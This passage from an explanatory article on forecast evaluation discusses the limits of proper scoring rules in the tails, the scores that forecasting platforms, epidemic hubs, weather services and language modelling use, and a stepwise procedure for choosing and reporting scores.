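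A proper score also cannot confirm that a forecast gets the far tail right. Waghmare and Ziegel report that Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb proved in 2019 that, under weak conditions, for any distribution there is another with a different kind of tail whose divergence from it is as small as one likes. An analyst who cares about once-in-a-century events has to examine the tail separately.

### What forecasters use in practice

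Conventions differ between fields, mostly because the forecasts come in different forms.

- **Forecasting platforms.** Waghmare and Ziegel report that Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, uses the logarithmic score, while Good Judgment Open, a similar site, uses the Brier score. The logarithmic score is practical on such a site, where participants know the rule and can keep some probability on every outcome.
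- **Epidemic hubs.** The COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted the weighted interval score because teams submit quantiles, not densities.
- **Weather forecasting.** Waghmare and Ziegel call the CRPS the most popular score for real-valued quantities in this field, and forecasters can compute it directly from their ensembles. Buchweitz and colleagues mention that it also stays proper under simple weights, which helps with severe weather.
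- **Language modelling.** Researchers use the logarithmic score almost exclusively, partly because the number of possible texts is so large that a score needing the whole distribution is hard to compute.

The quadratic score is less common. Buchweitz and colleagues mention its use in combining forecasts and in evaluating estimated distributions of network traffic.

Most of these reasons concern convenience. They explain why a field settled on its score, but someone making a particular decision may need a different one.

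### A procedure

1. Write down who will use the forecasts and what errors cost them. If there is one decision with a known loss, score that loss. Otherwise, use the five questions to name a main score, and publish the choice before anyone computes results.
2. Fix the other choices that can change the ranking. These include the units or transformation of the outcome, any weight function, the treatment of missing forecasts, the method of averaging and the significance test.
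3. Compute one distribution-based score and one density-based score. The CRPS is the obvious choice for the first. For the second, the logarithmic score is usually more informative. The quadratic score is the better choice when forecasts contain zero densities or when single outcomes must not dominate. If the forecasts have no densities, use the Brier score over bins fixed in advance.
4. If both scores give the same order and the differences are larger than chance would explain, report that order.
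5. If they disagree, look at the PIT histograms, the coverage of the 90 percent intervals, the average spreads and the bias. One forecaster will often turn out to be too wide or too narrow. Recalibrate the forecasts on data outside the test period and score them again.
6. If the disagreement remains after recalibration, let the main score decide and publish both sets of scores. The forecasters probably have different information, and a user with other needs may reasonably choose the runner-up.
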